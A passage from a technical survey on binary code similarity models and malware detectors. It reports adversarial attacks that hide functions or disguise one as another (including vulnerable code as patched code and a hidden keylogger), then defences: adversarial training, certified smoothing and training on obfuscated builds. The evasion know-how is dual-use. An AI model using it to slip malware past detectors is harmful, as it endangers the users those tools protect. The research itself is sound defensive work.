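The attack success rate is the share of attempts that meet a stated condition, and early studies used different conditions. In *FuncFooler*, Jia, Tang and colleagues (2022) hid functions from SAFE, Asm2Vec and jTrans, cutting the accuracy of all three to below 5% while altering less than 13% of the instructions. Capozzi's team (2023) counted an attack as successful when a similarity score crossed a threshold. Their best untargeted attack succeeded in 54% of cases against Gemini and in more than 90% against SAFE and a graph matching network.

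*On the Lack of Robustness of Binary Function Similarity Systems* (2025), a later and larger study by Capozzi, Tang and colleagues, scores attacks by rankings. The researchers compiled each function with two compilers at O0 and O3, so the pool contains four variants of every function. An untargeted attack gains 0.25 points for each of the function's own variants outside the first *K* results. For example, it scores 0.75 if three of the four variants are outside the first ten. A targeted attack gains 0.25 points for each variant of the chosen target within the first *K*.

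For untargeted attacks, this weighted rate equals one minus the model's recall after the attack, so it includes variants that the model would have missed even without the attack. The next table gives the average over eight models for the first ten results, before and after the attack. The "before" columns come from the team's counts for unaltered queries.

| Functions in the pool | Untargeted, before | Untargeted, after | Targeted, before | Targeted, after |
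|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 5% | 83.2% | 30% | 83.4% |
| 128 | 14% | 95.8% | 7% | 57.1% |
| 512 | 26% | 98.3% | 2% | 33.8% |

A larger pool makes it easier to hide a function and harder to imitate one, because there are more candidates for the ten results. In the smallest pool, the ten results include almost a third of the candidates, so the target's variants often appear there without any attack.

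Inspecting more results helped the defender, but only a little. With 512 functions in the pool, extending the list from ten results to 100 lowered the untargeted rate from 98.3% to 90.3%. Shuffling the pool at random would put about 20% of the variants in the first 100, but the attacked models put only about 10% there, so their rankings were worse than chance.

### Why a guided search beats random changes

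Random obfuscation samples possible changes to a program, whereas a guided search keeps only those that help the adversary. Suppose each change raises or lowers a similarity score by 0.02 with equal probability. After 30 random changes, the expected net change in the score is zero, with a standard deviation of 0.02 × √30 ≈ 0.11. A search that tries ten candidates at every step finds at least one that lowers the score with probability 1 − 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.999, so after 30 steps it has lowered the score by almost 0.6.

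Real changes interact, so this is only a sketch, but the team's random baseline is consistent with it. They applied the same kinds of change at random, for the same number of rounds, with a pool of 128. The rate for untargeted attacks was 50.2%, compared with 95.8% with guidance. For targeted attacks it was 7.5%, barely above the 7% for unaltered functions. This supports the expectation from section 1 that hiding a match is easier than faking one.

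A high score on randomly obfuscated code is therefore weak evidence that a model can withstand an adversary who can query it, and almost no evidence of how it handles imitation.

### Eight models under attack

Capozzi and colleagues attacked eight models: six introduced in earlier sections, plus BinFinder and PalmTree. BinFinder is a small neural network that reads features its developers chose to withstand obfuscation. PalmTree is a transformer that embeds single instructions, which a recurrent network then combines into one vector per function. The attacker had black-box access to each model, with unlimited queries and numerical scores. The attacker's search could reorder independent instructions, split blocks, add branches that never run and add code with no net effect. It ran for up to 30 rounds on each of 1,000 untargeted and 1,000 targeted cases per pool size.

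The table gives each model's recall in the first ten results from a pool of 128, on clean queries and after two untargeted attacks. One attack had no limit on added code, and the other was heavily penalized for adding code. The last column is the weighted success rate of the unlimited targeted attack.

| Model | Clean recall | After unlimited attack | After penalized attack | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
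| Trex | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.92 | 54.9% |
| Graph matching network | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 64.7% |
| SAFE | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.86 | 64.8% |
| BinFinder | 0.91 | 0.06 | 0.90 | 89.0% |
| PalmTree | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.86 | 63.6% |
| jTrans | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.75 | 45.3% |
| Zeek | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 26.1% |
| Gemini | 0.71 | 0.07 | 0.65 | 48.3% |
| Average | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.79 | 57.1% |

The average success rates were 95.81% for untargeted attacks and 57.06% for targeted ones. Under the strictest condition, in which all four variants must leave the first ten results (untargeted) or enter them (targeted), the rates were 92.8% and 39.9%.

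Successful untargeted attacks without a size limit added nearly 250 instructions to functions that originally averaged about 100. With the heavy penalty, successful attacks added about ten instructions on average, and recall fell only from 0.86 to 0.79. Attack success rates measured without a size limit are therefore hard to interpret.

The team also altered a disassembled representation of each function and did not produce running binaries. They designed every change to preserve behaviour and argue that an adversary could make the same changes in a compiler's assembly output. To claim that the attack works on real programs, a tester should rebuild each one and run its tests.

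Capozzi and colleagues conclude that the models that are most accurate on clean code are not the most robust. Trex, the graph matching network and SAFE had the highest recall on clean code, yet all three did worse after the unlimited attack than Gemini, which had the lowest recall on clean code. This evidence for a trade-off is weaker than it seems, because every model failed under that attack, with recall between 0.02 and 0.07. Under the penalized attack, Trex was again the best and Gemini was nearly the worst.

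The targeted results better support the more modest claim that clean accuracy does not predict robustness. BinFinder and PalmTree had almost the same clean recall, but attacks on BinFinder succeeded far more often. The team attributes this to BinFinder's reliance on features such as constants and lifted instructions, which added code alters directly.

Catalog1, the byte hash from section 2, had a recall of 0.60 after the unlimited attack, down from 0.69. That is much higher than the recall of any of the neural networks. The team suspects that the attack's changes barely affect the hash's input, so an adversary targeting the hash would make different changes.

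**Transfer.** An adversary without access to a model can alter a function to mislead a different model and hope it misleads both. Untargeted examples succeeded against other models 62.11% of the time on average, compared with 50.2% for random changes. Targeted examples succeeded about 9.5% of the time, compared with 7.5% for random changes. Hiding a model's scores would therefore do much more to prevent targeted attacks than untargeted ones.

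The success of transferred examples also depends on the model they are used against. BinFinder best withstood transferred untargeted examples, which succeeded 22.8% of the time, although it was the easiest model to mislead with a direct targeted attack. Zeek resisted direct targeted attacks best, but even random changes reached a success rate of 80% against it.

### Imitation without any queries

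Capozzi's targeted attacks needed the model's scores. *Attacking the First-Principle* (Sauger, Marion and colleagues, 2026) shows that one function can be disguised as another without those scores. Its system, Kelpie, uses only the source code of the two functions. It gives the first function a control-flow structure and a mix of instructions that resemble the second's, without changing what the first function does.

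The team tested about 10,000 altered functions on eight models. An attack succeeded if the model matched the altered function to the target and no longer matched it to its own original. 25% of the attacks succeeded against HermesSim, 74% against Zeek and about 40% on average. All eight models had an AUC below 0.5, meaning they tended to score the altered function as closer to the target than to its original. OLLVM's obfuscation hid functions but almost never made them match a chosen target.

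Copying only one aspect of the target was usually not enough to mislead the models. When Kelpie copied only the control-flow structure, HermesSim and Trex still had AUCs of 0.94 and 0.95. The full attack reduced the AUCs to 0.42 and 0.28.

The experiment may have favoured the attack because the models were trained on the target functions but not on the functions to be disguised. The test functions also made no system calls, and the attack requires the target function to be more complex than the one being disguised.

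In a second experiment, Kelpie disguised 60 vulnerable functions as their own patched versions. Between 24% and 35% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model. Some models were already unreliable at telling vulnerable from patched functions in unaltered code, where Zeek's AUC was 0.56 and Trex's was 0.68. Vulseeker had been perfect on unaltered code, but its AUC fell to 0.50 under attack.

### Attacks on malware detectors

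A malware detector usually classifies a whole file, which gives an adversary more places to make changes. For instance, Windows ignores extra bytes after a program's last section when it loads the program. Capozzi and colleagues point out that an earlier study, *Malware Makeover* (2021), misled detectors that read raw bytes, including commercial products, with changes such as reordering instructions. Similarity models are harder to mislead this way, and misleading them usually requires adding new instructions.

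Sauger and colleagues also built ten test programs by hiding a keylogger or a file wiper inside two ordinary applications, then checked whether similarity models would match the hidden code to the functions it imitated. They split each malicious program into two functions and counted a disguise as successful only if the model ranked the imitated function near the top of the results for both. HermesSim and, to some extent, Trex resisted the disguises when the imitated function had to be in the top three results, but most disguises succeeded when it only had to be in the top ten. Ten programs are too few to estimate success rates precisely.

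For detectors proper, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026), in *EXE-Bench*, provide a common test. They trained 30 Windows detectors on the same data and attacked them with working malware, using budgets that ranged from a few bytes to whole megabytes. They measure the budget by edit distance, the number of bytes that an attack inserts, deletes or replaces. Detectors that use hand-designed features, such as header fields and imported functions, withstood both the attacks and the passage of time better than most deep networks. Many of those networks were accurate only on programs from the same period as their training data. (Inlining, which section 4 covers, can also reduce a detector's accuracy, though no search guided the builds in that test.)

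EXE-Bench summarizes robustness as the area under a curve of detection rate against budget (the number of bytes altered), which can hide important differences between detectors. Suppose the largest budget is one million bytes. Detector A's rate falls from 100% to 50% after 100 altered bytes and stays there. Detector B's rate stays at 100% up to 10,000 bytes, then falls to 45%. A's area is about 0.50 and B's is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.45 ≈ 0.46, so A ranks higher even though B is far better against small changes. Testers should therefore look at the whole curve.

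### Adversarial training

The most direct defence is to add successful attacks to the training data with the correct labels. Section 9 covers training on altered graphs and other variants not produced by attacks. Sauger and colleagues applied Kelpie to 5,000 training functions, then fine-tuned three models for five rounds on equal numbers of altered and ordinary samples. The table shows each model's earlier scores, for the first ten results, after applying the changes they reported.

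| Model | Finds the original | Finds the imitated target | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph matching network | 0.40 → 0.50 | 0.57 → 0.13 | 0.39 → 0.05 |
| HermesSim | 0.15 → 0.76 | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.18 → 0.10 |
| Zeek | 0.11 → 0.14 | 0.72 → 0.56 | 0.65 → 0.41 |

The graph matching network learned to reject the false target but still missed the original half the time. HermesSim learned to find the original but still matched the false target as often as before, and Zeek improved little. For HermesSim, the paper's text reports a smaller improvement than its table does, with a remaining success rate of about a quarter.

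It is unclear how much this kind of retraining lowers accuracy on unaltered functions. Sauger and colleagues report that AUC fell by 0.08 for the graph matching network, 0.28 for HermesSim and 0.56 for Zeek. They say these drops are from the scores under attack, but Zeek's AUC under attack was already 0.10 and could not have fallen by 0.56. If the drops are from the scores on unaltered functions, they are severe for two of the three models. Anyone who retrains a model this way should report its search results on unaltered functions before and after retraining.

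The test also used the same attack as the training. An adversary can run a new search against the retrained model, so a fair test should repeat the attack from the beginning. Capozzi and colleagues argue for the same reason that researchers should work more on representations that are robust by design. *Explainer-guided Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Binary Code Similarity Detection Models* (2025) calls for defences against weaknesses that attackers can find with explanation methods.

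### Smoothing and certificates

Certified defences come with a proof that no change of a stated kind and size can alter the model's verdict on a given file. Ponte and colleagues describe two families for malware. Randomized smoothing classifies many randomly altered copies of a file and takes a majority vote, and its guarantee holds with high probability. De-randomized smoothing divides the file into fixed-size chunks, classifies each separately and takes a vote, and its guarantee can hold with certainty.

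Suppose a file has 1,000 chunks of 512 bytes, of which 700 vote "malicious" and 300 "harmless". Altering a chunk can change only that chunk's vote, so altering 199 chunks leaves at least 501 votes for "malicious" and the verdict stands. An adversary could therefore overwrite about 100,000 consecutive bytes without changing the verdict. But the guarantee no longer holds if the adversary changes a single byte in each of 200 chunks, or inserts one byte near the start of the file, which shifts the contents of every later chunk.

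A certificate covers a specific type of change as well as an amount. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) lists an earlier defence with a guarantee against overwritten and appended bytes, and another with a guarantee against a single run of altered bytes. Neither guarantee would cover a recompiled program, because recompiling makes small changes throughout the file.

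Giri and colleagues' own defence works on 2,381 features of a Windows program instead of its bytes. It sorts the features into groups of about 50, makes 50 copies of the feature list, removes a random 20% of the groups from each copy and adds noise to some of the rest. It then classifies each copy and takes a vote. They report that this defence resisted automatically rewritten malware better than the same type of classifier without smoothing.

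The certificate depends on the share of all possible copies that would give the same verdict, which the team estimates from 50 copies using the Wilson score interval. At 95% confidence, the share is at least 0.93 if the vote is unanimous and at least 0.67 if it is 40 to 10.

The usual proof for this kind of smoothing requires most copies to leave out the groups the adversary changed. Here, a changed group remains in 80% of the copies and could influence all their votes, so that proof would not cover even one freely altered group. Readers would need to check what limit on the size of the change supports the stated radius. The radius also applies to features, and a small program edit can change many of them at once.

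Smoothing lowers accuracy on non-adversarial files because it gives the classifier less information for each decision. A chunk of library code may look the same in malware and in harmless software, and a vote over chunks cannot use the relationships between them. Smoothing also takes longer, since every file needs many classifications.

The lost accuracy is hard to measure fairly because the detectors may have different false-alarm rates. Ponte and colleagues set the other detectors to flag 1% of harmless programs but left the certified ones on a plain majority vote, so they compared F1 scores to account for the difference. They left the certified detectors' threshold alone because moving it could invalidate the proofs. A buyer who needs very few false alarms may therefore be unable to get them by adjusting a certified detector's threshold.

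A certificate guarantees that a detector's verdict is stable, even if the verdict is wrong, so a malicious file labeled as harmless can still be certified. The useful figure is certified accuracy, the share of test files that the detector both classifies correctly and certifies against a stated change. A report should give it next to ordinary accuracy and the false-alarm rate on the same files.

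## Training on many compiled and obfuscated versions of the same code

Compilers and obfuscators cause many of a similarity model's mistakes, but they can also produce training data to correct them. A function's source code can be compiled in dozens of ways, and all the results are known to match without hand labelling. This technique, called data augmentation, differs from adversarial training (section 8) in that it requires no attack on the model. Most of the models in earlier sections are already trained on several optimization levels. It is less clear how much more versions help, and whether the benefit extends to compilers and obfuscators missing from the training data.

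### How contrastive training works

Contrastive training teaches a model by comparison:

1. Compile each source function with several compilers, optimization levels and obfuscators, and record which function each result came from.
2. Choose one compiled version as the anchor and another version of the same function as its match.
3. Choose compiled versions of other functions as non-matches.
4. Compute the embeddings, then adjust the model to bring the anchor closer to its match and move it away from the non-matches.

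A loss function turns the last step into a number to minimize. A common choice is InfoNCE, which *Similarity search generalisation in contrastive learning with InfoNCE loss* (2026) gives in this form:

loss = log(1 + Σⱼ exp((*n*ⱼ − *m*)/*τ*)).

Here *m* is the anchor's similarity to its match, *n*ⱼ is its similarity to non-match *j*, and *τ* is the temperature, which controls how much small differences in similarity count. The loss equals −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to the match among all the candidates.

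Suppose the match scores 0.8, a single non-match scores 0.6 and the temperature is 0.1. The exponential is exp(−2) ≈ 0.135, so *p* = 1/1.135 ≈ 0.88 and the loss is log 1.135 ≈ 0.13. At a temperature of 1, the model could reach 0.88 only by scoring the match 1 and the non-match −1.

### Choosing hard non-matches

A model learns almost nothing from a non-match it already rejects. If the non-match in the example scored 0.1, the loss would be 0.0009. At a score of 0.75, the loss would be 0.47, about 500 times as much. Developers therefore look for hard non-matches, which resemble the anchor but come from different source code.

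Taking non-matches from the batch, the group of examples that the model processes together, requires the least computation. Every other function in the batch serves as a non-match. A larger batch is more likely to include a non-match that is hard to distinguish from a match, but also a true match wrongly labeled as a non-match. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) warns of such mislabeling in large batches and narrow domains. Compiled code is especially prone to it because developers copy functions between projects (section 2).

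Another option is to search the whole training set for the closest non-matches. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026), a paper on document search models, keeps only candidates whose similarity is below 95% of the match's. If the match scores 0.8, the cutoff is 0.76. For compiled code, this rule could discard the pairing of a patched function with its vulnerable original, which is useful for training a model to tell the two apart. Removing copies by content hash and source label first makes it safer to keep close non-matches.

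### What more compiler settings restore

In *CLAP*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) match machine code with English descriptions instead of with other machine code. They compiled Ubuntu packages with six compiler versions at five optimization levels. GPT-3.5 described 2.6 million functions from their source code, and a smaller model trained on half of those descriptions wrote more. This produced 195 million pairs of machine code and description. CLAP learns to pick the right description for a piece of machine code from a batch of 65,536. Builds of the same function share a description, so training teaches the model to represent them similarly even though it never compares them directly.

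On BinaryCorp-3M, a smaller version of the dataset in section 3, CLAP had a Recall@1 of 0.719 between O0 and O3 in pools of 10,000, compared with 0.376 for jTrans. Between O2 and O3, the scores were 0.920 and 0.661. CLAP received no further training for this task, whereas jTrans did. (The paper gives jTrans an average of 0.571 over six pairs of levels, but the six scores average 0.539. CLAP's average is 0.836.)

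The descriptions may not explain all of CLAP's lead. CLAP also keeps strings and the names of external functions, which jTrans discards, and it was trained on far more code. Some test functions may have appeared in CLAP's training data, because Ubuntu distributes much of the same software as Arch Linux, the source of BinaryCorp. CLAP also performed poorly when comparing 32-bit with 64-bit code (section 5), so its training did not prepare it for every compiler setting.

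**Non-default flags.** OPTango, the transformer from section 3, was trained on programs compiled with 514 optimization settings. Geng and colleagues argue that versions this different should not have to share one location in the embedding space. They use the O0 and O2 versions of each function as two centres and assign every other version to the nearer one. Training pulls together versions in the same group, pushes different functions apart and leaves pairs from opposite groups alone. Each update uses only the most distant version from the same group and the closest different function. The team then reassigns the versions and repeats the process.

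A search has to include both centres, which doubles the pool. A small classifier avoids this by predicting which half to search, but it lowers Recall@1 by 1.4 percentage points on standard optimization levels and by 0.5 on non-default flags in large programs.

On those programs, OPTango's lead over jTrans was smaller on non-default flags (4.6 points) than on standard levels (6.7 points). Much of that lead comes from OPTango's use of the digits in numeric constants, which jTrans replaces with a placeholder. Removing this feature lowered OPTango's performance by 6.9% on standard levels and 5.9% on non-default flags. Training on hundreds of settings therefore improved the model less than the headline comparison suggests.

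### Non-matches with identical graphs

Training on more versions of the same code does not help if a model can still separate matches from non-matches by a superficial clue. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving ML-based Binary Function Similarity Detection*, looked for such a clue in control-flow graphs. They deleted random instructions from 5,000 functions, measured how the embeddings changed, and fitted simple models to find which features mattered most. Graph features mattered most for eight of eleven similarity models. The exceptions were SAFE, Trex and jTrans, which do not take the graph as input. The comparison somewhat favours graph features, because the instruction scores are averages over single instructions, while graph similarity describes the whole function.

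The team's direct test is stronger evidence. The team's tool, δCFG, pairs the blocks of two functions, starting from the entry, then makes the two graphs identical by adding empty blocks and branches that never run. The team took pairs of compiled versions with the same graph, where the model had ranked the true match first in a pool of 128, and changed the graph of one version. The true match then lost first place in 48% to 76% of cases for the eight graph-dependent models, but in at most 4.1% for the other three.

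The training data contributed to this dependence, because in samples from BinaryCorp-3M, pairs with identical graphs were 28 to 42 times as likely to be matches as non-matches. To correct the imbalance, Wang, Zhang and colleagues used δCFG to give 50,000 pairs of unrelated functions identical graphs, then added these pairs to the training data as hard non-matches. They fine-tuned six models and tested them on unaltered code with pools of 32. The table gives the gain in Recall@1 in percentage points. OrderMatters, XBA and DEXTER are other models that use the graph.

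| Model | O0 and O3 | O2 and O3 | Average over six pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph matching network | 12.7 | 1.8 | 7.7 |
| Gemini | 10.8 | 1.9 | 6.5 |
| Massarelli's network | 5.2 | 1.5 | 4.2 |
| DEXTER | 1.1 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| OrderMatters | 1.8 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| XBA | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The same fine-tuning without altered pairs raised the averages by at most 0.3 points, so nearly all of the gain came from the altered pairs. The often-quoted 12.7 points is the best single result. The small pool also makes the task easier than a real search.

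The team also split blocks and sometimes added branches, a change similar but not identical to those in the new training pairs. In pools of 128, the graph matching network's error rate fell from 46.1% to 32.8%, but XBA's fell only from 65.2% to 62.0%. These results do not show how the models would handle a real obfuscator.

### Removing instructions that reveal the compiler

Section 3 described how jTrans came to treat the security marker `endbr64` as evidence that two functions differ. Xu and colleagues built a tool, DiEmph, that finds and removes such clues:

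1. It samples 200 training functions and finds the instructions whose removal moves the embeddings unusually far.
2. It traces backwards from values that tend to survive optimization, such as return values, function arguments and global variables, to find which instructions contribute to them. It ignores calculations of stack addresses, which vary with the compiler.
3. It selects the four most frequent instructions that strongly affect the model but contribute little to these values.
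4. It deletes them from all training functions, fine-tunes the model again, and deletes them from every function the model later receives.

The analysis takes about half an hour per model, not counting fine-tuning. Removing more than six instructions worked less well, because some functions became too short to recognize.

Xu and colleagues trained jTrans and Trex on three datasets each, then tested them on seven projects that were not in the training data. Queries were compiled with Clang 10 at O0 and candidates with GCC 9.4 at O3, both newer than the compilers used for the training data. The table shows Recall@1 in pools of 500, before and after the repair.

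| Training data | Source functions | Average versions of each | jTrans | Trex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BinaryCorp-3M | 600,000 | 5 | 0.372 → 0.516 | 0.443 → 0.480 |
| BinKit | 126,000 | 36 | 0.454 → 0.494 | 0.337 → 0.377 |
| Marcelli's dataset | 110,000 | 40 | 0.413 → 0.473 | 0.257 → 0.322 |

The six repaired models averaged 0.438 on newer compilers, slightly above the original models' 0.431 on a familiar version of GCC. The repair also raised scores on familiar code by about 0.03, so a small gap between the two tests probably remains. The newness of the compilers may not explain all of that gap, because the familiar test used GCC for both sides of each pair, while the other test compared GCC with Clang.

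### Training on OLLVM and Tigress

The evidence for obfuscators is less encouraging. Section 6 gave some results from Uhm, Kwon and Koo, who trained one version of BinShot on OLLVM code and another on Tigress code. Their study, presented at the 2025 SURE workshop, asked four questions:

- **Can a model learn from obfuscated code?** To some extent. The OLLVM version beat the original BinShot on OLLVM code. The Tigress version roughly equalled it on Tigress code, after training on one software package compared with fifteen for the original.
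- **Does it generalize across ordinary and obfuscated code?** The OLLVM version did about equally well on both. The Tigress version was much better on ordinary code.
- **Is it robust to known obfuscation?** Yes. The high F1 scores in section 6 extended to the other known transformations, including virtualization (0.86).
- **Does it adapt to unknown obfuscation?** Poorly, as section 6 showed. The Tigress version did worst on OLLVM's three transformations combined, with an F1 of 0.37.

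The first answer is weaker than it looks, because the new versions also had a different encoder and tokenizer and accepted inputs twice as long. The high scores on known obfuscation may also be partly due to the data split, since the Tigress version's training and test functions came from the same package and shared a coding style. The result for virtualization does not carry over to commercial protectors such as those in section 7. Tigress turns each function into its own interpreter, which probably leaves more differences between functions than a shared interpreter would.

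More obfuscated code did not produce better transfer. The OLLVM version had about 685,000 obfuscated functions available and the Tigress version 59,000, yet the Tigress version scored higher on the tool it was not trained on. The two test sets may differ in difficulty, so this does not prove that Tigress code is better for training. The Tigress version also made more false matches. On OLLVM's flattening, its precision was 0.816 and its recall 0.352. With equal numbers of true and false pairs, it therefore accepted 0.352 × (1/0.816 − 1) ≈ 8% of the false ones. At that rate, a search through 10,000 functions would return about 800 false matches.

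Obfuscated training data can help general language models too. Wang, Chen and colleagues found that their OASIF training (section 7) improved function search and explanations of code, though models that were already strong gained less.

### Choosing versions under a fixed budget

A developer limited to a million compiled functions could use 200,000 source functions in five versions each, or about 28,000 in 36 versions each. Xu and colleagues' results favour the first option. After the repair, both jTrans and Trex did best with BinaryCorp-3M, which has many source functions and few versions of each. Before the repair, jTrans did best with BinKit, possibly because its wider range of compilers made clues specific to one compiler less useful. The datasets also differ in other ways, so these results are a reason to try more programs first but don't establish a general rule.

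The most useful versions of each function are those that the model will encounter in practice and currently gets wrong. A pilot test can measure recall for each change separately, and the developer can then add more versions for the changes with the lowest recall. The developer can drop builds with identical instructions, since they add nothing. Adding a second obfuscator would probably help more than adding strength settings for the first, because BinShot transferred poorly between tools.

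When drawing matching pairs for training, it is better to choose a source function first and then two of its versions. Drawing from all pairs at random would let a few functions dominate, because a function with 36 versions has 630 possible matching pairs, while one with five has ten. Non-matches need the same mixture of compilers and obfuscators as matches. If only the matches contained obfuscated code, a model could learn to treat obfuscation as a sign of a match.

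### Holding out whole transformations

A test of unfamiliar obfuscation has to keep it out of the training data (section 2). What exactly to withhold depends on the claim:

| Claim | What to leave out of training |
|---|---|
| Handles new random choices by a known tool | the test builds and their source functions |
| Handles a new implementation of flattening | one tool's flattening, alone and in combinations |
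| Handles flattening without having seen it | flattening from every tool, alone and in combinations |
| Handles a new obfuscator | everything that tool produced |

The rule also applies to pretraining and to the search for hard non-matches. Block reordering, in-place rewriting and added instructions are good candidates to withhold because ordinary compiler datasets do not include them. Uhm and colleagues used all three in their larger study. If developers adjust the model after seeing its results on a withheld transformation, they need another withheld transformation for the final test.

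Training can be summarized by the share of the performance lost to obfuscation that it recovers. Averaging this share over familiar obfuscators and ones withheld from training would hide the difference between them. Suppose Recall@1 is 0.90 on ordinary code. On a familiar obfuscator, training raises it from 0.40 to 0.70, which recovers 0.30/0.50 = 60% of the loss. On a withheld obfuscator, training raises it from 0.35 to 0.40, which recovers 0.05/0.55 ≈ 9%.

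### Checking accuracy on ordinary code

Both δCFG and DiEmph improved performance on ordinary code, so augmentation does not have to make a model worse there. Uhm, Kwon and Koo's results do not show whether training on obfuscated code does, because they compared each new version's scores on ordinary and obfuscated code but did not compare it with the original BinShot on ordinary code.

To detect a loss of accuracy, a tester should set aside ordinary queries and a fixed pool before training, then run the old and new models on both and compare the results query by query. For example, if the new model gets 40 of 1,000 queries wrong that the old model got right, and 20 right that the old model got wrong, recall@1 has fallen by only two points. If the changes were random, the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of about √60 ≈ 7.7, so a difference of 20 is unlikely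 to be chance. A test that treats the two runs as unrelated samples could easily miss this loss. But queries from the same project are not fully independent, so the tester should also check that the new errors do not all come from one or two programs.

Comparison with a third model, fine-tuned for just as long on ordinary code alone, separates the effect of the new data from that of extra training. The comparison should measure search performance as well as AUC. *Detecting Obfuscated Function Clones in Binaries* describes a model with AUC comparable to the state of the art but worse search performance. Retraining can also shift all the similarity scores, so an analyst who uses a fixed threshold has to recalibrate it.

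## Using intermediate representations and execution traces

Training on more versions of the same code helps least with transformations missing from the training data. Another remedy is to compare what functions compute instead of how their instructions look. A tool can approximate this comparison by translating the code into a simpler form, running it, or deriving formulas for its results.

### Two ways to multiply by eight

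These two functions both multiply a 32-bit number by eight:

```
first:   imul eax, edi, 8     ; multiply by 8
         ret

second:  mov  eax, edi
         shl  eax, 3          ; shift the bits three places left
         ret
```

The table shows how they differ at each stage of analysis:

| View | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | `imul` | `mov`, `shl` |
| Lifted code | multiply, set two status flags | copy, shift, set several status flags |
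| Simplified | return `edi * 8` | return `edi << 3` |
| Re-optimized | return `edi << 3` | return `edi << 3` |
| Outputs for 1, 5 and 2²⁹ | 8, 40, 0 | 8, 40, 0 |

Simplification removes the flags, which no later instruction reads, and the extra copy. An optimizer removes the last difference by replacing the multiplication with a faster shift. The two functions' outputs match even before these changes, but a few matching outputs do not prove equivalence, since a function that adds 35 also returns 40 for an input of 5.

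### Lifting and its errors

Lifting takes three or four steps:

1. **Decode.** A disassembler turns bytes into instructions and works out where the jumps lead.
2. **Translate.** The lifter replaces each instruction with elementary operations and spells out its side effects. On x86, `add rax, rdx` changes the status flags as well as `rax`. The disassembler Ghidra produces a form called P-code, and the analysis tool angr produces one called VEX.
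3. **Simplify.** The tool deletes results that nothing uses and traces copied values back to their origin.
4. **Re-optimize.** Some tools also run the lifted code through a compiler's optimizer. David, Partush and Yahav (2017), in *Similarity of Binaries through Re-optimization*, put both binaries through the same optimizer to bring them closer to a common form.

Re-optimization can turn a multiplication into a shift, but it does not normally turn vectorized code back into a simple loop.

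An error at any step ends up in the model's input. He, Lin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Code is not Natural Language* that indirect jumps are a common cause of such errors. If the disassembler leaves out the code at a jump's destination, every representation of the function is incomplete. If it keeps the code but doesn't link the jump to it, a model that takes instructions in file order still gets the correct input, while a graph model's input is missing edges.

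Overlapping registers cause subtler errors. After `mov eax, 0xAAA`, `mov al, 1` and `mov edx, eax`, the value of `edx` is 0xA01, because `al` is the lowest byte of `eax`. A tool that treats `al` and `eax` as separate registers would miss the second write. Lifters can also insert placeholders for rare instructions they cannot translate. Ghidra and angr can execute their lifted code, so a tester can run the lifted and original code on the same inputs and compare the results.

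### HermesSim's graph

HermesSim, which had many of the best scores in earlier sections, builds what He and colleagues call a semantics-oriented graph from P-code. Take this fragment:

```
r0 = load 0x1000
r1 = r1 + 2
store r1 at address r0
r3 = call Foo(r0)
```

The graph has three kinds of edges. Data edges connect each value to the operations that use it, so the store depends on the first two lines. Control edges represent jumps. Effect edges preserve the order of memory operations. The call to `Foo` has to stay after the store because `Foo` might read the memory that the store changes. No edge connects the first two lines, so swapping them leaves the graph unchanged.

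HermesSim's graph omits each instruction's position, the block that contains it, and the registers and stack slots that hold temporary values. It keeps registers that the function reads before writing, because these usually hold arguments. HermesSim also ignores text strings and the names of external functions, and it replaces numbers that occur in fewer than 1% of training functions with a placeholder. A multiplication and a shift remain different nodes, so the network has to learn from training pairs that they can be equivalent.

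To find out which parts of the graph matter, the team trained the network on simpler versions of it and averaged ten runs. The table gives Recall@1:

| Input | Processor and word size, pool of 100 | Optimization level, pool of 100 | All settings, pool of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control-flow graph | 0.943 | 0.695 | 0.337 |
| Data edges between instructions | 0.934 | 0.764 | 0.374 |
| Control edges added | 0.946 | 0.772 | 0.386 |
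| Effect edges added | 0.951 | 0.780 | 0.401 |
| Instructions split into tokens | 0.955 | 0.792 | 0.413 |
| Temporary storage removed (full graph) | 0.955 | 0.810 | 0.438 |

Data edges account for most of the gain across optimization levels. Across processors, the control-flow graph alone does nearly as well as the full graph. Effect edges lowered the score from 0.753 to 0.748 in one test across compilers. The team suspects the cause is the stack accesses that compilers add, which vary with the optimization level and processor.

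HermesSim's accuracy depends on both its graph and how it combines the vectors of the graph's nodes. The network merges hundreds of these vectors into one embedding using six separately learned weightings. With the simpler single weighting that this design builds on, Recall@1 in the last column fell from 0.438 to 0.326. That is slightly below the control-flow graph's score with six weightings, so comparing two complete systems cannot show which representation is better.

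HermesSim also did well on real firmware. In a pool of 62,605 functions from 12 images, it missed an average of 4.8 of 85 known matches for ten vulnerable functions. Trex missed 47 and a graph matching network 48. The team found the known matches by inspecting each model's first 20 results, so the 85 would not include a match that every model missed.

Information from outside a function can also help. BinEnhance adds relations between functions, such as calls and shared data, to existing models. Security Boulevard (2026) reports that applying it to five models, including HermesSim, raised mean average precision (a measure of how high true matches rank) from 53.6% to 69.7%.

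### Re-optimizing after inlining

Lifting one function at a time does not undo inlining. *OpTrans* (Sha, Lan and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by rewriting the binary before comparing functions. It decides which callees to inline, copies them into their callers and optimizes the result.

The last step, optimizing the code after copying it, distinguishes OpTrans from tools that only copy code. Suppose a caller uses the function `cap` from section 1 with a limit of 10. A compiler that inlines the call can put the constant 10 directly into the comparison, but a plain copy still reads the limit from a register. Optimizing the copied code can remove this difference.

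On BinaryCorp, OpTrans outperformed earlier models by an average of 21.5%. Adding its rewriting step to other models improved them by up to 32.1%. Like the other expansion methods in section 4, OpTrans needs callees that still exist as separate functions. An error in rewriting can also change what the function does.

### Running the code

A tool that runs a function needs inputs for it, and a stripped binary does not specify which inputs are valid. *PEM* (Xu, Xuan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the main functions of the Coreutils programs `cat` and `touch`. Random command-line options send both into nearly identical error-handling code, so the two functions appear similar.

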